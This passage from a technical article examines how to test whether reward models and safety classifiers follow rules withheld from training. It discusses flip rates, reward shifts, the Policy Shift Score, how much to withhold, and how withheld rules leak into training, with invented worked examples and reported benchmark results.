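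In two invented pairs of answers, "prefer the shorter answer" favours A, but only B has sources. The margin is B's reward minus A's. In the close pair, A is slightly shorter and the margin is −1.2. In the lopsided pair, A is much shorter and the margin is −2.5. The developer then puts the sourcing rule at the top of the configuration, so B should win both. The held-out model raises each margin by 1.5, and the fully trained reference raises each by 3.0.

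| | Margin of B over A without the rule | Held-out model with the rule | Fully trained reference with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair | −1.2 | 0.3, reversed | 1.8, reversed |
| Lopsided pair | −2.5 | −1.0, not reversed | 0.5, reversed |
| Flip rate | | 50% | 100% |

The held-out model has half the reference's reward shift and, by coincidence, half its flip rate. With two close pairs, both models would have a flip rate of 100%, and withholding the rule would seem to have done no harm. With two lopsided pairs, the held-out model's flip rate would be 0%, and the rule would seem to have had no effect, even though it raised B's chance of being preferred from 8% to 27%. The held-out model's reward shift is 1.5 in all these cases.

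A verdict reverses only when the shift exceeds A's lead. If the leads in a test set are spread evenly between 0 and 3 points, a shift of 1.5 reverses half of the verdicts. If they are spread between 0 and 6, it reverses a quarter. Flip rates for different rules are therefore not comparable unless the competing rules are about equally strong. A withheld tone rule could have a higher flip rate than a withheld sourcing rule just because the developer tested it against weaker competing rules. Reporting the average shift and the average lead next to the flip rate lets readers check for this.

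The flip rate is still worth reporting. A developer who uses the reward model to pick the better of two answers gets A whether the margin is −1.0 or −2.5, so a shift that doesn't change the margin's sign has no practical effect for that use. In real tests, the two models will also start from different margins because they come from separate training runs, so the developer has to calculate each model's shift from its own starting margin.

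### How accuracy can mislead

The results on Preference Bench showed that a model can give the correct verdict under a rule because it already preferred the answer the rule favors. Testing the same pair without the rule shows when this happens.

Accuracy averaged over both configurations is a weak measure of how often a model makes the required change. Suppose two models are tested on 100 pairs, with and without the rule, and each gets 120 of the 200 verdicts right, an accuracy of 60%. The first is right on both sides of 60 pairs and wrong on both sides of the other 40. The second is right on both sides of only 20 pairs and on one side of the other 80, mostly because it gives the same verdict twice. The first model therefore makes the required change three times as often. In general, if every pair has two opposite correct verdicts and a model's accuracy is a, the share of pairs with both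 verdicts right can be anywhere from 2a − 1 to a (or from zero, if a is below one half).

Song and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, the Policy Shift Score, in their test of image classifiers. They calculate it as follows:

1. Group the test cases that have the same image and the same category of risk, such as violence or privacy.
2. Within each group, form every possible pair of a policy that allows the image and a policy that blocks it.
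3. Count a pair as correct only if the classifier is right under both policies.
4. Take the share of correct pairs in each group, and average the groups.

Suppose two policies allow an image and two block it, which makes four pairs. A classifier that gets three of the four verdicts right is 75% accurate, but its one mistake makes two of the pairs wrong, so the group's score is 50%. Averaging by group keeps an image with many policies from dominating the result. If each image had just one allowing and one blocking policy, the score would equal the flip rate.

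Song and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of blocked images that deserved blocking with the share of images deserving it that the classifier blocked. These are some of their results, each averaged over the two halves of the test:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
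| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |

The small safety classifier GuardReasoner-VL-3B scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on F1 but far lower on the Policy Shift Score, with 3.2 against 45.5. A classifier can get a high F1 by blocking a lot. If half of the cases deserve blocking, blocking every image gives an F1 of 67. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give a Policy Shift Score of about 25, so GuardReasoner-VL-3B must have given most images the same verdict whatever the policy.

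The score has the same weakness as the flip rate, because it gives no credit to a classifier that moves most of the way towards the right verdict without reaching it. A developer with access to the margins should also report the reward shift.

### Tests that reverse the criterion

Researchers have tested several models by changing the rules and checking whether the models' verdicts change accordingly. The tests below show how to measure a correct change and how often models fail to make one, even under familiar kinds of rule. They do not withhold a rule from training, and many of their criteria, such as brevity or a formal tone, would have appeared in any language model's training data.

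Pitis and colleagues built a 2024 dataset, Reasonable Preference Reversal, of answer pairs in which each of two criteria favours a different answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its more than 20,000 examples. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the other covers sales and supply chains. A criterion asking for nutritional and historical facts favours the first, and one asking about the effect on the food industry favours the second. The researchers had people check 100 examples without seeing the labels, and their judgments agreed with 97% of the labels.

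When given the criterion, GPT-4 Turbo reached 90.1% accuracy and UltraRM, an ordinary 13-billion-parameter reward model, reached 87.6%. These figures count each verdict separately, so GPT-4 Turbo got both verdicts right in somewhere between 80% and 90% of the pairs. The researchers deliberately made the choice easy to avoid doubtful labels, so scores would probably be lower for less clear-cut rules.

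A second version of the dataset replaces the criterion with a description of the user's situation. For the pizza essay, it describes a student writing for a nutrition class or one preparing for a business competition. The answers and the correct verdicts stay the same, but GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell to 74.8% and UltraRM's to 77.3%. The model has to work out what the student needs from the scenario, so this tests more than rewording. Still, the drop is a warning that a model can apply a rule well in one form and much less well in another.

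Pitis and colleagues also tried an instruction that should remove a preference without reversing it. They told the models to rate the answers at random as part of a game of nonsense. On Preference Bench, a model that complied would agree with the original labels half the time. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them 49.3% of the time, while Prometheus-2 agreed 87.6% of the time. A reward model can face a milder version of this when a new rule favours B just enough to cancel A's lead. The correct margin is then close to zero, and a flip rate can't show whether the model's margin is close to zero too.

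Bagaria and colleagues reversed criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote the marking criteria. They took 1,000 conversations with answers by two language models, Gemma and LLaMA, and used a third, Mistral-7B, to rewrite one criterion for each conversation to require the opposite. The researchers then inspected the rewritten criteria. One judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assessed whether each answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one. Its verdict flipped for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's.

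The judge, the conversations and the method were the same in both cases, so the gap between 16.8% and 32.2% comes from the answers. In most of the failures, the judge found that the answer violated both the criterion and its opposite. This happened for 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of LLaMA's. The judge can be right about both, since an answer that never mentions ambulances fails both "tells the patient to call an ambulance" and "tells the patient not to call an ambulance". The flip rates therefore probably understate how well the judge followed the criteria. A developer can avoid this problem by comparing two answers under each rule, as the withheld-rule experiment does, and choosing pairs in which the reversed rule clearly favours the other answer.

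In a companion test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. For each of 493 conversations, Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. The judge's verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of cases and in the wrong direction in 17.8%. Counting every change as a success would have given 55.5%, so a flip rate has to take direction into account. About 60% of the individual verdicts were right.

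The judge also did poorly when the criterion stayed the same, so its low flip rates under reversed criteria may come from weak judgment in general rather than a specific failure to respond to the change. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a small model from 2024, and stronger judges may well do better.

### Tests that remove or reorder rules

Reversing a criterion changes the rule itself, whereas *LPG* deleted only the violated rule from a policy and left the wording alone. The withheld-rule test makes the same comparison in the opposite order, between a configuration that contains the rule and one that doesn't, so the shift in reward has the same size and the opposite sign.

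*LPG* compares three conditions: the full policy, no policy, and the full policy minus the violated rule. Removing the whole policy lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points because the models then called almost everything safe, so all of them evidently used the policy in some way. When only the violated rule was removed, the flip rate was 36% for DynaGuard-8B, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B (82% when it reasoned first). DynaGuard-8B therefore seems often to have responded to the presence of a policy without relying on the specific rule that the content broke.

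*LPG* includes a 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard in its main benchmark results but leaves it out of this test, so no classifier here matches the Qwen models in size. Larger size is normally an advantage, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain the low score, but a same-sized comparison would have been cleaner.

The other weakness is more serious. With the full policy in place, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 63.1% and an F1 of 26.9 on the same benchmark. Together with the other two models' figures, these imply that it detected at most about a third of the violations, so it can't have changed its verdict from unsafe to safe in 64% of all the unsafe cases. Either the 64% covers only the violations that Qwen3-4B detected, in which case the three flip rates cover different sets of cases, or it includes cases that the model had called safe all along, in which case the test rewards a model for missing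 violations. Counting a case only when the verdict was right both before and after the deletion, as the Policy Shift Score does, would remove this ambiguity.

*LPG* also tests whether the order of the rules matters. The rules in these policies have no ranking, so the verdict should be the same in any order. The models judged 2,000 examples with the rules in original, reverse and random order, using a setting that removes randomness from their output.

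| Model | Same verdict across orders | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-3B | 65.7% | 60.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.6% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 86.7% | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 89.1% | 77.3% | 77.7% |

Measuring only accuracy would have missed much of the problem. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B was about equally accurate in every order, but only because gains and losses cancelled out; its verdict depended on the order in 11% of cases. GuardReasoner-3B became more accurate when the order changed, although it was the least consistent of the four. DynaGuard-8B gave the same verdict more often than the ordinary Qwen3-4B, but when its verdict changed, the change was usually for the worse. The models differ in family and range from 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the table can't show what makes a model sensitive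 to order.

Sensitivity to rule order can also distort a withheld-rule test. Adding a rule at the top of a list moves every other rule down by one, so if the verdict changes, the developer can't be sure that the new rule's content was responsible. The developer can control for this by putting a harmless rule in the same place, such as "use standard spelling" when both answers already do. The margin should not change, and any change is an estimate of the effect of position alone.

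### Comparing an edited rule with a paraphrase

*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest precedent for measuring the reward shift itself. It presents LatentGRM, a reward model that reads a list of criteria and picks the better of two answers. LatentGRM uses a sequence of internal states that is much shorter than the written assessments similar models produce.

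For each of 398 pairs of answers, the researchers prepared three versions of the criteria: the original, one with a single criterion paraphrased, and one with the meaning of that criterion changed to favour a particular answer. For a question about who created Superman, the original criterion was that the response should be concise and avoid unnecessary elaboration. In the paraphrase, the response had to be brief and contain no extraneous information, and in the edited version it had to give thorough detail beyond the minimum. Another language model, GLM-5.2, wrote the changes. In a separate call, it checked that the paraphrase kept the meaning and identified which answer the edit favoured, without seeing the benchmark's labels or LatentGRM's verdicts.

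Yuan and colleagues then measured the log-odds between the two answer labels, averaging over both orders of presentation. The edited criterion moved the log-odds towards the favoured answer by an average of 4.58, multiplying the odds by almost 100. The paraphrase had a much smaller effect. Most of the difference between the two appeared in the second half of the model's evaluation. This is consistent with *LPG*'s higher flip rate for the model that reasoned first, although Yuan and colleagues did not test a model that answers immediately.

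They also checked whether the edit had changed the evaluation or only the final choice of label. They gave LatentGRM the original criteria but fed in the internal states it had produced under the edited ones. The preference still moved by 2.75 on average, which means that much of the edit's effect came through the evaluation.

The 4.58 change in log-odds is larger than a developer should expect from adding a rule. The Superman edit replaces a criterion favoring short answers with one favoring long answers, so the short answer loses an advantage and the long answer gains one. If the two criteria are equally strong, adding either one to a list that had neither would change the log-odds by about half as much, or 2.3.

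The small average for paraphrases shows that paraphrasing did not systematically favour one answer, but individual verdicts could still have changed. Yuan and colleagues averaged signed changes, so shifts towards the favoured answer in some pairs could cancel out shifts away from it in others. To test the fourth requirement, a developer would need the average absolute change, or the share of verdicts that differ between wordings.

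With that correction, almost the same design can be used for a withheld rule. For each test pair, the developer measures the margin without the rule, with the rule, and with two or three paraphrases of it. If the margin varies as much between paraphrases as it does between having the rule and not having it, the model is responding more to the rule's wording than to what the rule requires.

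## How much to withhold: a wording, a rule, a family or a whole rule book

In the bus lane example, the developer withholds "every figure must have a source" but leaves two other sourcing rules in training, one about quotations and one about original documents. A model trained on those two rules has already seen attribution rewarded, while a model trained without any sourcing rules has to infer more. The same test pairs can therefore give a good result when the developer withholds only one rule and a poor result when the developer withholds the whole family of sourcing rules.

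The table lists the choices from narrowest to widest, using the 12 rules from the example. "New" means new to reward-model training, since the starting model was already trained on text about sources, jokes and privacy.

| What is new | What training still contains | What the developer supplies at test time |
|---|---|---|
| A wording | "Every figure must have a source" | "Say where each number comes from" |
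| A limit or exception | "Use no more than three paragraphs" | "Use no more than five paragraphs" |
| A rule in a known family | The other two sourcing rules | "Every figure must have a source" |
| A family | Only length, tone and privacy rules | "Every figure must have a source" |
| A rule book | All 12 rules | A hospital's own rules for patient leaflets |

### New wordings and new limits

If a reward model passes when a training rule is reworded, its rewards don't depend on the rule's exact wording. This is weak evidence that it follows rules, because language models represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways. A model that has memorised what to reward under the rule "every figure must have a source" will probably treat a paraphrase the same way.

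It is also hard to make the withheld wordings very different from the training wordings. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a safety classifier called AdaGuard (not the AdaGuard of Feng and colleagues), which reads a user's message and a list of policies and gives a verdict on each policy. To make the policies, they had a language model write several descriptions of each category of harm. They then used a numerical measure of text similarity to try to split each category's descriptions so that those in the training set differed from those in the validation set. This failed because the descriptions within each category were too similar.

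Failing on a new wording is more informative, provided the new wording is as clear as the old one. Yu and colleagues tested how the phrasing of a principle affects their reward model, RewardAnything, on pairs in which the wrong answer is often longer and better formatted than the right one. The model could do worse with the principle "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" than with the vague "Good responses are preferred". The largest improvement came from adding an explanation of how to combine the two aims, with correctness first and detail as the tie-breaker. If a developer's paraphrase drops such an explanation, a lower score would not mean that the model had memorised the old wording, because the new rule is also worse.

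When the withheld rule changes only the limit in a trained rule, the reward model has to apply the new limit as well as recognise the topic. If it picks the right answer, a simpler explanation is that training on "use no more than three paragraphs" taught it to score shorter answers higher. Most test pairs can't rule this out, because the shorter answer wins under either explanation. The developer needs pairs for which the old and new limits give different winners.

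Suppose answer A has two paragraphs and no sources, while answer B has four paragraphs and a source for every figure. The configuration ranks a paragraph limit above a sourcing rule. If the limit is three, B breaks it, so A should win. If the limit is five, both answers meet it, so the sourcing rule decides and B should win. A reward model that only favors short answers will score A higher in both cases.

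Exceptions work the same way. Kazemi Rad and colleagues gave their policy-writing model example policies, including one that bans requests for step-by-step help with illegal activities but allows questions about the legal framework around them. A developer could train on the ban alone and add the exception at test time. Only requests that fall under the exception would then test anything new.

### New rules in a known family

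Withholding a whole rule prevents the model from recognising a sentence it saw in training. If it still follows the rule, it has used the rule's text to judge answers that training never labelled by that standard. But it may have done this by analogy with a rule it was trained on. A model can treat the withheld rule "every figure must have a source" as roughly the same as the trained rule "cite the original document where one exists" and judge many pairs of answers correctly.

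To measure how far this shortcut goes, the developer can replace the withheld rule in each test configuration with its closest relative from training, work out which answer would win, and count how often the same answer wins under the real rule. If the substitute gives the right winner in 70% of cases and the held-out model is right in 72%, the model could have got almost its whole score by treating the new rule as the old one. The best test of whether it did is the pairs where the two rules give different winners, such as those in which one answer cites an original report but also contains unsourced figures.

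RewardAnything is a good example of a test at this level. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand and sorted them into five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. Style has 47 principles and tone has 36. One of the style principles favours clear, concise language without jargon. They sampled 50 of the 200 for the test and used the other 150 for training. The training and test prompts also came from different datasets. Training used about 4,000 ranked lists of answers, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

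RewardAnything was 81.9% accurate on this test, compared with 71.3% for its starting model and 67.4% for the version without principles. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an ordinary reward model not trained to follow principles, got 71.4%, about the same as the starting model. An accuracy of about 70% is therefore little evidence of rule-following, and RewardAnything's gain of about 10 points above that matters most.

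The improvement appears in all five categories:

| Category of principle | Starting model | RewardAnything | Gain in points | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 67.8% | 81.1% | 13.3 | 81.7% |
| Style | 70.7% | 82.1% | 11.4 | 82.2% |
| Logic | 72.1% | 82.0% | 9.9 | 83.8% |
| Content | 74.7% | 84.2% | 9.5 | 86.0% |
| Tone | 74.6% | 82.2% | 7.6 | 81.6% |

The gains were even across the five categories, so no single easy category produced the result. But the split did not withhold any category entirely. If Yu and colleagues' sample took a quarter of each category, about 27 of the 36 tone principles stayed in training, and a withheld principle about an encouraging tone may have closely resembled one of them. The even gains would fit a general ability to apply principles equally as well as they would fit a model that handles withheld principles by analogy with trained ones in the same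 category. Retraining the model five times, leaving out a different category each time, would help to distinguish these explanations.

RewardAnything may also have scored well because it learned the judges' preferences, since language models acting as judges labelled both the training and the test data by the same procedure. Those preferences alone can't explain its score of 81.9%, because the version without principles learned from the same judges and scored 67.4%. They could still explain some of the 10.6-point gain over the starting model, which wasn't trained on the judges' labels.

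The results also can't show how much withholding the 50 principles lowered the score, because Yu and colleagues did not train a model on them. A reference model trained on all 200 might score 83% on the same test, a difference of about one point, or 92%, a difference of about ten. To find out, they could divide the 200 principles into four groups of 50, train four models that each lack one group, and train a fifth on everything. These five runs would test every principle once while withheld and give each group a reference score.

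A holdout can also be narrower than it sounds. Kazemi Rad and colleagues reserved 20 categories of harm for testing before they generated any policies. They sorted the names of 130 categories into 20 clusters of related harms and drew one category from each. This made the test varied but left 110 categories in training, or five or six for each one withheld, so most withheld categories probably had close relatives in training. Withholding whole clusters would have tested new families of harm.

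It is harder to tell how much the final test set withholds. Its messages came from public safety benchmarks and often fell outside the 20 reserved categories, so too few of them broke a policy. The researchers therefore generated extra policies to match the messages. A language model then sorted all 3,170 test policies into 15 broad groups. No group name exactly matches a training category, but the groups include violence, hate speech and sexual content. The training data very likely covers the same harms under other names, because it came from general safety datasets with more than 100 categories.

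On this test, training raised AdaGuard's F1 for individual policies from 74.8 to 80.1, and from 26.8 to 64.5 with a weaker starting model. These gains are on policy texts that were absent from training, but they don't show that the classifier can handle an unfamiliar kind of harm. There is also no model trained on the reserved categories for comparison, so we can't tell how much performance was lost by withholding them. When the researchers counted one verdict per message, Gemma 4, a general model with 26 billion parameters and no safety-classifier training, scored 88.8, compared with 88.2 for the much smaller AdaGuard.

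### New families

When the developer withholds all three sourcing rules, the remaining rules give the model no direct reason to prefer sourced answers, so success is much better evidence that the model works from the rule's text. General quality could still explain the result. Sourced answers also tend to be careful and detailed, and a model might favour careful answers more strongly whenever the configuration contains a strict-sounding rule that it doesn't recognise.

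Supplying the opposite rule tests whether the model is following the rule or just favouring careful answers whenever it sees a strict one. Some products have a good reason for a rule such as "do not name sources", for example when the sources are confidential. The margin should move towards B, the sourced answer, when the rule asks for sources, and towards A when the rule forbids naming them. If the model favours careful answers under any strict rule, the margin will move towards B both times.

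The boundary between one family of rules and another isn't always obvious, but a psychology experiment on rule learning suggests a way to draw it. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, showed language models text descriptions of objects that differed in size, colour and shape. Labels marked some objects as "wudsy", and the models had to work out what the word meant, such as "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object". Loo and colleagues withheld 20 of 112 such rules, then tried rules built from new primitives, the basic concepts that make up the rules.

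A model trained on "blue", "small" and other rules of the form "one or the other, but not both" has seen every part of "blue or small, but not both", just not in that combination. A rule with a new primitive contains something that no training rule used. The models in this experiment inferred hidden rules from examples and never received them in words, so we can't tell from their scores whether a reward model would follow a written rule. The distinction is still useful for planning. For example, "Every figure must have a source" requires a model to find the figures, recognise a source and check each figure in turn. If the developer withholds the sourcing family but keeps "do not name private individuals", the model still practises searching an answer for every instance of something, and the only part it hasn't trained on is the idea of a source.

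Ashok Kumar and colleagues came close to a family-level test with their essay scorer. In each round they withheld both rubrics for one skill, but the rubrics for different skills overlap.

Yu and colleagues tried RewardAnything on one principle about safety, which was further from its training because the 200 principles concerned the quality of a text. The principle required an assistant to refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and offer gentle alternatives instead of blunt refusals, and it set priorities among these aims. They trained an assistant using RewardAnything's scores and 2,000 prompts. After training, the assistant refused slightly fewer safe requests and still refused most harmful ones, and more of its refusals were constructive.

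This result is encouraging, but it covers only one principle, and the tone category contains rules related to gentle refusals. Yu and colleagues compared the assistant with one trained on an ordinary reward model's scores. They didn't test an assistant trained on scores from RewardAnything's starting model, so training on the 150 principles may have contributed little. Because they judged the assistant's final behaviour, the result doesn't show how often the reward model ranked individual answers correctly.

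### New websites and new rule books

A new rule book changes more at once than a new wording, rule or family. The hospital's rules for patient leaflets might contain unfamiliar families of rules, define familiar terms differently and put safety warnings above everything else. A model that follows them has done what a new customer needs. If it fails, the developer learns little about why, because the topics, the style of writing and the priorities are all new.

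Many rules can stay the same even when the setting changes widely. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect when an AI agent using a website breaks a written policy. Their benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, contains 59,997 pairs of a policy and a task record, drawn from 2,195 policies and records of 733 tasks. The tasks cover five domains: Reddit, maps, the software platform GitLab, a shopping site and that site's administration pages.

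The standard split puts each of the 733 records in either training or testing, and both parts cover all five domains. It doesn't separate the policies, so the same policy can appear in both parts, attached to different records. High accuracy on this split shows that the classifier can apply policies to new behaviour, but not that it can follow new policies.

Wen and colleagues also tested domains that were absent from training and report that the classifier stayed accurate. This is a wider test, but a withheld domain may still have rules like those in training. One of their policies forbids clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step, and another forbids submitting a form with mandatory fields left empty. Both make sense on almost any website, so a classifier could learn such rules on the shopping site and apply them to the new buttons and pages on GitLab. To measure the effect of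 new rules, a developer would have to compare the policies across domains and report results separately for those without a counterpart in training.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* describes a harsher test, which trains image classifiers on one policy and tests them on four others. The five policies range from L1, which allows everything, to L5, which bans even a picture of a kiss. L3 and L4 are close to mainstream norms. The researchers made 62 pairs of nearly identical images by editing the harmful part out of harmful images. People then labelled every image under all five policies.

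The scores below are for classifiers trained on labelled examples. The other columns give F1, but the L1 column gives accuracy because no image breaks that policy.

| Policy used in training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

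Training on L1 produced a classifier that labels every image "safe". This was predictable because every training label was "safe", so the classifier could get all of them right without using the image or the policy.

The classifier trained on L5 gained 14 points on its own policy, while its scores on the other four changed by between −7 and +4 points. L2 was hard from the outset, with the starting model reaching an F1 of only 20.6, so the trained classifier's 19.2 there is weak evidence of a failure to adapt to an unfamiliar policy. The starting model scored 70.3 on L5, but a classifier that blocked every image would score about 74, because 59% of the images break L5. With so few images, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

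Overall, training on one policy taught these classifiers little that helped with the others. But a classifier that always receives the same policy can learn its training labels without using the policy's text, so this result doesn't prove that classifiers can't generalize to a new rule book. A fair test would train a model on several rule books and then evaluate it on another.

The same researchers come closer to this with a classifier trained by reinforcement learning on an older dataset, where the labels depend on the policy supplied. It averaged 45.6 over the five new policies, compared with 48.7 for the starting model. A version trained on edited image pairs like those in the test reached 49.4. Neither result is clear evidence that training helped with new policies. RewardAnything's gain of 10.6 points on new rules is much larger, but the two studies differ in their models, materials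 and measures, so how much each withheld may not be the main reason for the difference.

### Leaving the rule out of the test as well

Some experiments withhold a policy from training and don't give it to the model at test time either. They measure how well the old rules cover new cases, not whether a model can follow a new rule.

PolicyMem, the safety classifier by Bei and colleagues described earlier, was nearly as good at ranking unsafe responses above safe ones when one set of policies was missing (93.0%, down from 95.8%), but it had no new policy to read.

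Its design explains why it did so well. PolicyMem turns each policy into a region of an abstract space and gives a response a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches each region. The highest of these scores serves as the measure of danger. Bei and colleagues prove that when one policy is missing,

highest remaining score ≥ score under the missing policy − distance to the nearest remaining policy

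Here the distance between two policies is the largest difference between the scores they can give to the same response. Suppose a response would score 0.8 under a missing policy on threats, and a remaining policy on violence is 0.1 away from it. The response then scores at least 0.7 under the violence policy, and the classifier will probably still flag it. The theorem holds for any response, but its guarantee is weak when the nearest remaining policy is far away. PolicyMem's small drop suggests that most of the missing policies were close to a remaining one.

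Carry-over of this kind is useful in a safety classifier, which should catch dangerous responses that nobody wrote a policy for. In the experiment on reward models, it has to be subtracted, so the reward shift measures only what changes when the developer adds the rule.

### What a wide holdout takes away

Withholding more makes the test harder to pass by analogy, but it also changes the training. In the 12-rule example, deleting the affected configurations removes a quarter of all configurations for a single rule but 62% for a family, so the random-loss model matters more at the family level.

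Relabelling the affected pairs keeps more data but gives the model much less practice with three competing rules, which it will face in the test. When the developer removes a family, 49% of the configurations drop from three rules to two, and 12% drop to one. The developer can avoid this by replacing each deleted rule with one from the remaining families before working out the new winner.

Withholding a family can remove practice in a skill as well as data, and the skill is harder to restore. The length family contains "use no more than three paragraphs", the only one of the 12 rules that sets a numerical limit. A model trained without that family may score low on this rule in the test because it miscounts paragraphs, rather than because it fails to follow a new rule. One remedy is to add a rule that requires counting to another family, such as "use no more than one exclamation mark" under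 tone. The model then practises counting without learning anything about length.

If the held-out model can write text, the developer can check for a missing skill more directly by asking it how many paragraphs an answer has. With a scalar reward model, the developer can compare its scores on pairs of answers that differ by one paragraph with its scores on pairs that differ by ten. If the model follows the rule only when the difference is large, poor counting is a likely cause.

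Wide holdouts also give fewer results to average. There are 12 rules but only four families, so one unusual family makes up a quarter of the average. A developer may have only two or three rule books, in which case it is better to report each result separately, because an average would suggest more precision than so few results can support.

The most informative design withholds the same rule at two levels and uses the same test pairs both times. In an invented example, the starting model gets 68% of the verdicts right on the sourcing rule, and the fully trained reference gets 92%. A model trained without only this rule gets 76%, and one trained without the whole sourcing family gets 70%. The first held-out model is eight points better than the starting model, but six of those points disappear when the related rules are also withheld. If a random-loss model rules out the smaller training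 set as the cause of that drop, the first held-out model was relying heavily on analogy with the related rules.

Running both levels for all 12 rules takes 17 models: 12 that each leave out one rule, four that each leave out one family, and the reference. With three random seeds per model, that is 51 training runs, compared with 39 for the rule level alone. A developer on a smaller budget could train the four family-level models, the reference, and a rule-level model for one rule in each family, which takes nine models, or 27 runs.

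### Matching the test to the expected change

The right level to withhold depends on what will change once the reward model is in use. If editors will only reword existing rules, the developer should withhold wordings. If customers will mostly adjust limits, such as the maximum length of an answer, the developer should withhold limits. If customers will add rules similar to the existing ones, it should withhold individual rules. A company that wants to move from news summaries into medical advice should withhold whole families of rules, and one that sells its reward model to other companies should test it on rule books that its own staff didn't write.

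Past rule changes are a better guide to how much to withhold than guesses. A developer can take the last 50 rules that customers added or edited and compare each with the rules that existed at the time. Applying the old and new rules to the same pairs of answers and counting how often they favor the same one measures closeness better than comparing their wording, because "use formal language" and "use informal language" differ by two letters but require opposite verdicts. A new rule that agrees with an old one on 95% of the pairs is close to a rewording, while one that agrees with every old rule only about half the time probably belongs to a new family.

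The developer can then weight the test results by how often each kind of change occurs. Suppose 40 of the 50 changes were rewordings, eight were new rules in known families, and two introduced new families. If the held-out models get 90%, 76% and 70% of verdicts right on these kinds of change, respectively, the expected accuracy on the next change is 0.8 × 90 + 0.16 × 76 + 0.04 × 70, or about 87%. This average is suitable for planning routine work, but it hides the lower accuracy on new families. If one of the two new families concerned medical safety, the developer should use the 70% figure to decide whether to use the model for it.

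## How a withheld rule leaks into training

To withhold the rule "every figure must have a source", the developer deletes that sentence from the training configurations. The model can still learn much of the rule from other rules, the labels, test material that slipped into training, or the text its starting model was trained on. This leakage raises the held-out model's score, so the developer may conclude that the model can follow new rules when it had already partly learned this one.

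### New answers are not a new rule

A rule can leak into training even when its examples are withheld. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, trained a reward model on about 33,000 judgments of whether an answer satisfies a short principle, such as "clarity of guidance". A language model had extracted 1,414 different principles from comments people wrote about the answers. The reward model takes a prompt, an answer and a principle, and its reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No".

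To test it, Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs of answers. Each pair has one answer that people marked as having a fault, such as "contains repetitions", and one they marked as not having it. The pairs come from a validation set never used for training, so the model hasn't seen them before.

Not all the rules in the test are new. Wang and colleagues turned the label "contains repetitions" into the principle "avoidance of repetition", and they give that phrase as an example of a principle when describing the training data. The model scored 100% in this category. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on similar data but given no principle, scored 89.7%. The category has only 39 pairs, so the difference is four pairs.

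The 100% score shows that the reward model can apply a familiar rule to new answers, not that it can follow a new rule. This isn't a fault in the benchmark, because Wang and colleagues don't present it as a test of unseen principles.

### Other rules that teach the same thing

A withheld rule leaks most directly when the training rules include a paraphrase of it. Suppose the withheld rule is "every figure must have a source", but a colleague once added "never state a number without saying where it comes from" to the training rules. In almost every case where a sourced answer wins under the withheld rule, it also wins under the paraphrase, so the experiment only tests whether the reward model can handle new wording. Such a paraphrase is unlikely in a list of 12 rules that one person wrote, but quite likely in a list of several hundred that a whole company has added to.

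Training on the opposite of a withheld rule leaks less of the rule, but still a lot. A model trained on "do not name sources" learns to find the sources in an answer and lower the reward for them. To follow the withheld rule, it only has to raise the reward instead, so the test covers only that reversal. Sun and colleagues turned random principles into their opposites while training SALMON, and a developer who copies this method has to keep both the withheld rule and its opposite out of training.

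A broader rule can also imply the withheld one. Under "make every claim checkable", the sourced answer about the bus lane should win, because a journey time is a claim and the city's traffic survey makes it checkable. The training set then contains comparisons that reward sourced figures, along with ones that reward sourced quotations and dates. Narrower rules also leak the withheld rule, because a model trained on "every figure about health must have a source" only has to extend that rule to other subjects.

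If customers will mostly write special cases of existing rules, the developer can leave the broader rule in training. But the developer then can't use the result to predict how well the reward model will follow a rule when training includes no broader version of it.

### Labels, prompts and answers

The withheld rule can leak even if no remaining rule concerns sources. Formal answers may cite sources more often, so "use formal language" would reward sources too. Or the judge that labelled the comparisons may have favoured careful answers, which may also cite sources more often. To check, the developer can take the training pairs in which only one answer has sources and count how often that answer wins. If the labels don't favour sources, it should win about half the time. If it wins 70% of the time, the model will learn from the labels to prefer sources.

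A constant preference for sources cancels out of the reward shift but not out of the flip rate. In the bus lane example, the unsourced answer A led by 1.5 points under the length rule. If the model has learned from the labels to add one point for sources under every configuration, A leads by only 0.5. A weak shift of 0.6 is then enough to reverse the verdict. Without the leak, the same shift would have left A ahead by 0.9.

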